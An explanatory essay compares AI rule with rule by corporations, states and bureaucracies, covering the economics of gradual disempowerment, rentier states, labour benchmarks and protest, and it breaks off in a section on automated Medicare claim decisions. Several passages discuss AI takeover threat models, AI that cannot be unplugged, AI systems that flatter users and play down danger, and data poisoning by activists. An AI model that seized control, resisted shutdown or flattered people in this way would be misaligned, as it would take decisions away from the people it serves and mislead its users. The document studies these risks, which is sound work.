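The science fiction writer Charles Stross came to this idea while trying to explain why so many people think voting changes nothing. *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010) summarises his answer, which was that corporations gained the legal standing of persons and then captured democratic politics through open and subtle bribery. They reward the executives and politicians who serve them, but their goals aren't human. An extract in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) adds that these "non-human entities with non-human goals" use their media reach to distract people from threats to their own survival. Stross compared the result to the aftermath of an alien invasion.

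In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk to a hackers' congress, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A corporation has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance. It also shares with all other corporations the goal of bringing in money, because a firm that fails at this goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. Its staff, including the chief executive, are as replaceable as the cells in a body. Stross likened corporations to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns every scrap of metal into them, whatever that does to people.

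Stross's main example was the car industry. Mass motoring needs oil, roads and filling stations, so the companies that profit from it lobby for laws and town plans that suit cars, at the expense of buses and trams. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year. But Stross also pointed out that cars lacked standard seat belts in the 1950s and crumple zones in the 1970s, and he credited government regulation with the improvement. By his own account, then, an organisation that single-mindedly chases money can do much less harm when it is restrained.

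Frase likes the argument but thinks Stross blamed the wrong thing. Following Marx, Frase argues that the driving force is capital, meaning money that people use to make and sell goods in order to end up with more money. Owners and workers both have to do what this process requires. On this view, no single company is in charge, and abolishing one would leave the others under the same pressure.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, compared technology companies to Elon Musk's example of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Like the AI, he argued, these companies try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the side effects. Both lack insight, the psychologists' term for recognising one's own condition. The people who run companies presumably have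 insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang concluded that technologists were probably sincere in fearing superintelligent AI, but that their fears reflected their own attitudes more than any real danger.

### States, markets and bureaucracies

The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to governments in *The Handover*. He begins with Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an automaton, an artificial man built out of people. This artificial man is no cleverer than its parts, and Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members. But it can act on a scale no individual could, and it keeps working whether clever people or fools are in office. Modern states and corporations are also like machines in that they are easy to copy from place to place. Runciman thinks this helps explain why Denmark and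 South Korea are both so prosperous despite having so little else in common.

Runciman thinks rule by artificial agents has done both good and harm. He credits states and corporations with helping to overcome poverty in many places and to eliminate disease, but he also blames them for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see the likeness in how markets and bureaucracies handle information. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) called them vast, inhuman systems that have a drive to expand but no real purpose, and that treat people, including their own staff, "like straw dogs". Farrell (2023) explains how they work in *Shoggoths amongst us*. A battery manufacturer needs to know only what lithium costs, not how it is mined, and an official needs to know only which category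 a family falls into. Both systems let millions of strangers cooperate by discarding most of the information about them, and anyone whose case depends on a discarded detail is likely to find the system monstrous.

The choice of what to discard can also shift money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, retell a case from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and mixed good grain with worse, using just enough good grain for the blend to pass as the more valuable grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical. Farrell and Shalizi think large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, belong in the same category as prices and grain grades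 because they too compress an enormous amount of human activity into a usable summary.

These writers disagree about whether such systems have goals of their own. Stross and Runciman treat corporations as agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as agents, and Farrell says much the same about markets. The disagreement matters for predicting a robot revolt, but it makes little difference to a family that has lost its housing because of a system's decision.

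### What the likeness can prove

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed with Chiang that companies and superintelligent AI would have something in common. Facebook's staff know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and a future AI might likewise understand human values without caring about them. But Alexander objected to using the likeness as evidence that AI is no threat. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes this as proof that such plants will never exist.

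He also distrusted Chiang's psychological explanation, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Alexander had known amateurs who heard a patient say that a husband hated the couple's children, decided that the patient was the one who secretly hated them, and then learned that the husband was abusing the children.

Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, which is a fair reading of most of the essay. But Chiang also inferred that fears of AI need not "reflect a real threat", and Alexander's objection to that inference is sound. The same objection applies to the claim that AI rule would make no difference, because equally indifferent rulers may produce different outcomes.

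Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, used the resemblance between corporations and AI more carefully, to test arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The standard argument is that people will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and that the systems will be able to take control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replaced "AI" with "corporation" in this argument. Corporations also pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human ones, and corporations can do things far beyond any individual. Yet most people think corporations cause problems that society can keep under some control. Unless the argument's defenders can name a relevant difference between corporations and AI, the same reasoning implies that corporations will probably cause a catastrophe too. Grace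 suggested three possible differences: corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat; they may not be smart enough to destroy the world; and they may not be coherent enough to do so.

That is a good challenge to anyone who is certain of extinction. It gives much less support to the no-difference claim, because people can lose their homes and doctors without humanity dying out.

Corporations may also be too mild a comparison. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. States also have a worse record. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. A defender of the no-difference claim could say that this happened without AI, but most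 governments in most years do nothing of the kind, so something usually restrains them.

### What restrains the existing machines

People who work for a company or a government, unlike the cells in a body, can refuse an order, leak it or quit. This is the most obvious weakness in Stross's picture of interchangeable parts. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, took documents to a newspaper in 2021, though most resistance is quieter than hers. Chiang is probably right that companies seldom reward employees for resisting, so it would be a mistake to rely on them to do it.

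Suppose a city housing office approves 80 of every 100 requests for emergency housing, and a new director orders its caseworkers to approve only 60. Half of them obey. Another 30 per cent approve 70, because they can't bring themselves to turn some families away, and the remaining 20 per cent keep approving 80. The office ends up approving 67 in every 100, so the director gets 13 of the 20 cuts. If the city receives 10,000 requests a year, 700 households get emergency housing that they would have been refused by software that followed the order exactly.

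The numbers are invented, but many people expect AI to have this effect, and some look forward to it. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote that a chief executive's command now loses some fidelity at each link in the chain. He expected that executives would in future say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would answer "how high?" Ball connected this with the theory that the president should have complete control of the executive branch.

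Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the wider economy, and there is no formula for trading one off against the other. Officials at every level settle conflicts like this all the time, and Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can simply take over the task. Their argument is convincing for vague or contradictory instructions, but much less so for orders that need hardly any interpretation, such as an order to approve fewer applications, and these can do a lot of damage.

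Companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Both companies and governments are slow. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that a corporation has no basic speed advantage over its staff. A thousand employees can read a thousand files at once, but they can't think through one hard question a thousand times faster than one employee can. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve how they work often create more paperwork. Software is different because engineers can run it faster and rewrite it.

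Corporations already outpace the law. Stross cites a European rule on website cookies that took effect in 2011, when companies had other ways of tracking people, and a court ruling that Uber was a taxi service, which came eight years after the company started. If regulators are years behind organisations that run at human speed, they will presumably fall further behind faster ones. Regulators could use AI themselves. Grace thinks people with good AI tools might come close to independent AI systems on large, one-off tasks, but she expects the independent systems to keep an advantage where events move quickly. Judges would also still need time to hear both sides.

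Corporations are often bad at pursuing a single aim. Stross conceded that they have several agendas, including profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is running them. Marti (2012), in *Sunday reading*, made a similar point about junior staff in reply to Stross's earlier post. They often have the knowledge and day-to-day authority, but their incentives are further from the firm's than senior managers' are. For example, a sales team on commission may sign customers who will never pay.

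AI may not be single-minded either. Grace describes a range from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature, and she sees no guarantee that commercial AI will end up near the far end. Farrell and Shalizi cite research in which language models become less coherent the longer they reason. So the contrast with corporations is weaker on this point than it looks. But a muddled company can still make one department single-minded by giving its software one number to improve. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of researchers at Netflix who tried to train a system to produce good art by maximising viewing hours. The researchers replaced a goal that people argue about with one that a computer can pursue continuously.

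Finally, courts and legislatures can break up or dissolve a corporation, because the law created it. Before 1844 a British company needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament to exist. American antitrust action split the Bell telephone system into seven regional companies, although Stross complained in 2017 that they had largely joined up again, as one would expect from Frase's argument about capital. AI could be harder to stop. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* argues that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. If an AI overlord were owner-directed, a judge could at least fine or imprison its owner, but no owner could make a self-directed one stop.

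### Two opposite conclusions

People who accept that corporations are a kind of machine can conclude that AI adds nothing new. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers comes close to this view in an abstract quoted in Gizmodo's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and asks people to attend to corporations, the artificial creatures they already live among. Farrell likewise says that learning machines won't rise up against us any more, or any less, than markets and bureaucracies already have. But he expects AI to change those older systems to a "modest-to-substantial" degree, which is inconsistent with the claim that AI adds nothing new.

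The opposite conclusion is that corporations and states have been tolerable because they were restrained, and that AI removes those restraints. Stross came to this view. He said that the legal checks which work poorly against corporations would work even worse against true AI, and that new uses of AI would warp societies more badly than corporations had. He was also sure that self-directed AI wasn't coming any time soon. That judgement now looks wrong, but his warning also applies to ordinary companies using fast software. Runciman notes that states and corporations have never entirely stopped being made up of humans, and that thinking machines may change this. Two of the best-known advocates of the comparison therefore reject the conclusion that the no-difference claim depends on.

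Chiang moved in the same direction and made an early form of the deployment reply. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes a 2021 interview in which he said that most fears of technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". In a 2023 New Yorker essay, he compared AI to a management consulting firm. Executives who want to lay people off can pay consultants to recommend it, then say they only followed expert advice. AI can give them the same excuse. TIME's *Ted Chiang* reports his broader argument that AI threatens to widen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changes.

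Companies already hire consultants, but consultants are expensive, so companies use them only for a few big decisions. Cheaper software can supply a recommendation, and an excuse, for every rent increase and every dismissal. Many writers on the analogy miss this because they treat corporations and AI as separate things. For the question of who gets what, the most important fact is that corporations use AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says openly in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that he will ignore this fact for simplicity.

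Removing the restraints wouldn't necessarily make things worse. If the director of the hypothetical housing office ordered caseworkers to approve all 100 requests instead of 60, and they resisted in the same proportions, only 93 families would get housing, while obedient software would house all 100. Restraints weaken kind orders as well as cruel ones, so without them people's lives depend more heavily on whoever gives the orders.

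### What would decide between them

Whether people would notice AI control depends a good deal on how much their present treatment is determined by written rules rather than by the employees who apply them. A parking fine is the same whether a person or a camera issues it. A decision about whether somebody is too ill to work depends far more on the person making it, so software could change it a great deal.

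The restraints might also survive in another form, if people learn to distort the information that AI systems receive. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect this to continue if the leaders start relying on AI-written reports, since officials can tamper with the documents that the AI reads. Tenants and patients may find their own ways to mislead AI systems, though they have fewer resources than a provincial governor.

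Public complaints would be a poor guide, because people used to form letters may not realise that software now writes them. The most useful evidence would come from an organisation that kept its aims and rules while software took over from its staff. If similar applicants still received much the same decisions, and about as many won on appeal, the staff had been adding little, which would support the claim that AI control would make no difference. If refusals or errors jumped, the staff had been protecting people from the organisation. But organisations often buy software because they have decided to spend less, and the cuts themselves would cause some of the harm. Researchers would need to compare these organisations with others that made the same cuts without adopting the software.

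## Why institutions serve people, and what happens if they need them less

The caseworkers in the hypothetical housing office could soften their director's order because the director needed someone to carry it out. Governments and companies also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for a population has a reason to keep it healthy, housed and reasonably calm if it provides the ruler's money and army. AI could take over these roles, which would remove that reason. This is the main argument that AI control would greatly change people's lives.

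Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of why institutions serve people. In their account, people keep the economy and the state working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying, because a firm that depends on its workers has to pay them, and their spending gives other firms a reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence may be the more important kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

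### Wages and spending

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of that output as pay for more than a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because she earns money by doing something useful for someone else.

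Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that could also work out which sum to do, and why, would leave much less work for people to move on to. Firms would then pay wages to fewer people, and people without an income have no influence over what firms produce.

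Companies have strong reasons to replace people with AI systems even if none of them wants the result. It takes years to train an engineer, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human employees but mostly not to software. A firm that insists on human checking may also lose business to a faster rival that doesn't.

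Some of the damage can come before AI is able to replace people. A student who expects software to do translators' jobs won't train as a translator, and an employer who expects the same won't pay for the training. Good translators then become scarce before the software is ready, which makes the software more necessary.

Wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth could wrongly suggest that workers are safe.

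### What a government gets from its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. They draw on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that states became more responsive because rulers needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service. A government that wants a productive workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and grant political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn them into democracies two generations later.

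AI could change the tax part of this relationship. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, workers receive 60 per cent of it, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. AI then triples national income, while workers' share falls to 10 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax that workers pay | 18 | 9 |
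| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

The government can now cover all its old spending with 30, give workers another 30 to replace the wages they lost, and still have 30 left. So it can afford basic provision much more easily than before, but it also has much less to lose by withholding it. A general strike would once have cost the government at least 60 per cent of its revenue, and now it might cost 10 per cent.

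The change also affects which public services pay for themselves. Suppose a health and training programme costs the government 1 and raises workers' income by a tenth. Before AI, the programme brings in an extra 1.8 in tax, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund it. Afterwards it brings in only 0.9, so it loses money, and the government will keep it only if somebody in power wants it for another reason.

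These figures are invented, and the weakest assumption is that the government can tax profits as easily as wages. Owners can move profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate. If the government collected only 10 per cent of all non-wage income, its total revenue would be 36. That would cover the old spending of 30 but fall far short of replacing the lost wages. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after people.

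The calculation also leaves out votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Citizens whose labour nobody needed could also protect themselves by voting, as long as elections decided who governed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because pensioners have children and grandchildren whose work the country does need.

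Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but have less influence over policy. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. AI-written law might become so complicated that citizens couldn't understand it without AI help. They also think a government would lose less by taking rights away from people who contribute little. Elections still matter even though politicians already depend on officials and lawyers to draft laws. The threat to rights is the most worrying point, because no modern democracy has had to survive with most of its citizens economically unnecessary.

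### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already tax their people little because they live off oil income. Political scientists call these rentier states, and they use the term "resource curse" for the way countries rich in oil or minerals often serve their people badly. Some writers expect income from AI to have the same effect, which they call the intelligence curse.

*Position* overstates the comparison when it says that most citizens of the rentier states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

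The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

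Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion in the south when he came to power in 1970. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still have to buy their obedience, and income from AI wouldn't by itself make a government abandon its citizens. The danger would be much greater if AI also protected the ruler from revolt.

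The statistical evidence on oil's political effects is fairly good but disputed. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. He also linked oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect and missed other differences between countries. They compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that natural resources fuel authoritarianism. Andersen and Ross replied that the two centuries need separate treatment. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized control of it, and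 from about 1980 oil did make a transition to democracy less likely.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does little political harm until a government collects the money from it. AI is therefore most like oil in a state that owns AI companies or taxes them heavily, and less like it where the companies keep their profits or earn them abroad. The finding is also about dictatorships lasting longer, not democracies collapsing. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it saved much of the income in a fund for the public.

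AI could be worse than oil in some respects. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells, but AI could do both jobs. An oil state also has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, while nobody expects AI to run out. But an AI company has to keep beating its rivals, whereas an oil field keeps producing without a new invention every few months. If competition stays fierce, much of the benefit could reach ordinary customers as lower prices, leaving less income for a government or a few owners.

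### Culture, and how trouble spreads

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, by which they mean beliefs and habits as well as art. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A community that adopted a ruinous enough ideology tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideology died out too. If AI systems can write, promote and pass on ideas, an ideology could last even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

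Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small, as they say, so Sydney is better evidence that AI personalities can spread than that they can damage a culture.

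*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at the same problem in individual conversations with AI. Following an AI's advice becomes disempowering if the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or makes value judgements that aren't really their own. Otherwise, it need not be any more disempowering than following a doctor's advice. The paper suggests that if people who rely on AI in disempowering ways get more done than people who don't, employers will prefer them, and a growing share of important work will reflect values that people working alone would have rejected.

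Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions runs in both directions. A working institution may correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but the industry can also influence the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to influence their regulators.

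Even if the government fully replaces lost wages, workers can become dependent on it. In the calculation above, a payment of 30 would leave workers no poorer than before, but half of their income would now come from the government. They would lose some of their economic power over the state, which could now easily punish dissent by stopping the payments.

The argument about culture is the weakest of the three because nobody has a good measure of whether a culture serves its members, whereas a country can measure how much tax its workers pay. The arguments about jobs and taxes don't depend on the one about culture.

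### How far AI has replaced people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. Neither is a standard official statistic, so for now the best evidence comes from tests of what AI can do and from ordinary employment figures, which give very different impressions from each other.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

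Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or six out of 240 projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a score of 15.8 per cent, equivalent to about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the newer Fable 5.2 had improved in coding, reasoning and vision, so 15.8 per cent probably understates what AI can do now.

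A score of 15.8 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8 per cent of all jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that tests like this one use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, and that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a digital profession. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and cope when they change their minds. The index also leaves out all work that people can't do remotely, such as nursing, building and cooking.

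Employment figures show no mass replacement of workers yet. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Spending on AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or near full employment.

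Other numbers in the report are worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year and prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before. The labour force also shrank by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could stay low even if AI were driving people out of the job market. But retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labour force, and these totals don't separate AI's effect from theirs.

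The United States is still close to the "before" column of the calculation, since employers need people and the government needs their taxes. There is reason to doubt that this will last, because the test scores have risen much faster than institutions usually change. Today's low unemployment doesn't disprove the argument. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the job market looks healthy until fairly late.

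### Who would own the machines

Critics of the argument often start with ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that human wages could vanish but points out that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can copy them so cheaply that competition should drive their wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

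This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor, but it is less comforting for people who own very little. In the same calculation, before any taxes, imagine that a tenth of the population owns nine-tenths of the capital, while the rest own the other tenth and do all the paid work. At first the majority receives 64 out of 100, with 60 from wages and 4 from capital. After the change it receives 57 out of 300. National income has tripled, but most people are slightly poorer, while the owners' income has risen from 36 to 243. If everybody had owned an equal share of the capital, everybody's income could have tripled.

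Wide ownership would help a great deal if people had it before their wages fell. But their property would be safe only as long as the government protected it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't in a world without paid work. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would also leave people dependent on whoever controls the government.

The critic concludes that power would become concentrated among a few people, not that all humans would lose it. The United States, China and a few companies lead in AI. If their AI systems did what they were told, the few dozen people in charge would have every reason to keep power and the means to do so. The critic guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though researchers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

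Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument answer that leaders can keep their titles while losing their power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends them. But this example also weakens their argument, because English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, which nobody could have missed. A more plausible danger is that leaders would accept a bad bargain. A president or company founder might agree to be immensely rich and powerful for life and let the AI take over afterwards, and rivals might then feel they had to do the same to keep up.

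The critic is probably right that a few people are more likely to end up in control than nobody. But this doesn't support the no-difference claim, because a family that can't afford food is no better off if the people who own everything are human. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could bring great abundance and freedom. He also explores the unlikely but severe danger that AI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break. The critic and Carvalho are describing an owner-directed overlord, which could change people's lives as much as a self-directed one.

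### Better advice and better government

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents truthful AI advisers as a major source of hope. If current policies were leading to disaster, a superhuman adviser could warn a head of government and help rival leaders agree on something safer. Cooperation would be easier because there would be few leaders involved and they would have to deal with one another repeatedly.

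Leaders would still have to ask AI for advice and accept it. Governments that ruin their economies could usually have found an economist to warn them. Advice also helps people without power much less. An AI can explain to a worker exactly why no one will hire her, but that doesn't give employers a reason to.

The critic's attempt to improve Kulveit and colleagues' case makes the same hope look fragile. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete for users. Many people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down any danger. They come to believe it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on projects of no value to anyone, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. Other people insist on truthful AI, but they dislike the whole situation and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The critic found this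 version more convincing than expected, but still considered it less likely than a human power grab.

A bolder objection is that people should want AI to govern. The critic calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that keeping them in charge of well-aligned AI might one day look like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If the critic is right, AI rule would make most people's lives far better, which also contradicts the claim that it would make no difference.

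Whether an AI system serves people depends on whom it is aligned with. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system in it follows its instructions exactly. Software in a benefits agency might do exactly what the agency wants, which might be to pay fewer claims. The agency would have little reason to buy an AI that looked after the claimants' interests instead.

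### Whether people would fight back

The critic also expects that a gradual loss of influence would leave time to respond. People would see the problem develop, understand it better than anyone can today, and have powerful AI to help them fix it. Jedlička (2026) takes this much further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' treat people as onlookers while technology pushes society in one direction. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises to stop it.

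Jedlička expects AI to create two opposing camps, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence to it. There is some historical support for this. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers at risk from AI are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than labourers did.

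He calls the possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to change the AI that companies and governments build. Fear of losing control could then prevent that loss. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger worker protection and social security than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies.

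Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution. They think these methods get weaker as AI replaces the people who use them. AI-equipped police might also break up a protest before it grows. But he is right that they say little about the transition, when people are angry and still have some power.

The opposition so far is a limited test. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Activists have since gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Residents have fought data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, mainly over their use of water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge planned data centre, but the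 developer went on with the project outside the city limits.

None of this has stopped the industry as a whole. AI investment was still lifting American manufacturing in November 2026, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index came after the writers' victory and the Tucson vote. Jedlička judges that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, though he expects them to grow. He may well be right, because with unemployment at 4 per cent most people haven't yet lost anything to AI that would make them protest.

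Both victories also fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument fairly well. The studios gave way because they couldn't make programmes without writers. Tucson could refuse because the developer wanted something from the city, and its refusal mattered less once the developer found another way to proceed. Protest works best while companies and governments still need something that people can withhold. It is uncertain whether people will become angry enough to act while that is still true, and the anger could come too late if wages rise before they collapse.

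Jedlička accepts that a revolt might fail, and that crushing it could entrench the existing order for decades. If he is right about the conflict but wrong to hope that it changes the outcome, people would live through years of strikes, riots and repression as they lost their influence. They would certainly notice that their lives had changed, but they might not blame the right cause. Jedlička remarks that the political effect of layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames.

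## What happened when software began deciding health care and welfare claims

Employers still need most people's labour, so nobody can yet observe what happens when they stop needing it. But governments already use software to help decide who gets medical treatment and welfare payments. These cases directly test the deployment reply, because any change in people's lives came while the same officials stayed in charge.

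### The steps of an automated claim decision

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles decisions about people, using anything from fixed rules to modern AI. Welfare agencies and health insurers use these systems in much the same way. The organisation sets an aim, such as paying fewer invalid claims, and turns it into something a computer can measure. The system checks each claim against a rule, or scores it by comparing it with past cases, and sorts claims into those to pay and those to question. An employee may look at the questioned claims before the organisation refuses them. The claimant then gets a letter and either challenges the decision or gives up.

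Suppose a welfare office has 100 caseworkers who each decide 1,000 claims a year, and one of them misreads a rule about part-time work. At most 1,000 claimants are at risk, and anyone who applies again may get a different caseworker. If the office's software contains the same misreading, all 100,000 claimants are at risk, and applying again is useless because the software repeats the mistake. The software is also fast enough that the office could send thousands of wrong letters before a complaint reached anyone who understood the program. However, a programmer can correct the software once for everybody, while the office would have to retrain caseworkers one at a time.

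The time allowed limits how well the employee can check a claim. A nurse with three minutes per file can notice a missing document but can hardly reconsider a diagnosis.

Appeals catch few mistakes because few people appeal. Medicare, which covers older and disabled Americans, has a private version called Medicare Advantage. A letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) cites a 2018 finding by the health department's inspector general that these private plans reversed 75 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The inspector general also found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1 per cent of refusals. So out of 10,000 refusals, about 100 were appealed, 75 were reversed, and 9,900 went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most of the 9,900 refusals may have been correct. But if even a tenth were wrong, 990 patients lost care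 they were entitled to, 13 times the number who won on appeal. The figures cover 2014 to 2016, before insurers had today's AI.

### Medicare before and after WISeR

In traditional Medicare, where the government pays the bills itself, doctors usually treated the patient first and sent in the claim afterwards. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, notes that doctors needed advance approval (prior authorisation) only for a short list of services, such as implanted spinal stimulators and repeated ambulance rides. Contractors checked few of the other claims. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, cites a 2016 finding that people reviewed less than 1 per cent of claims by hand. Medicare paid the contractors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decided.

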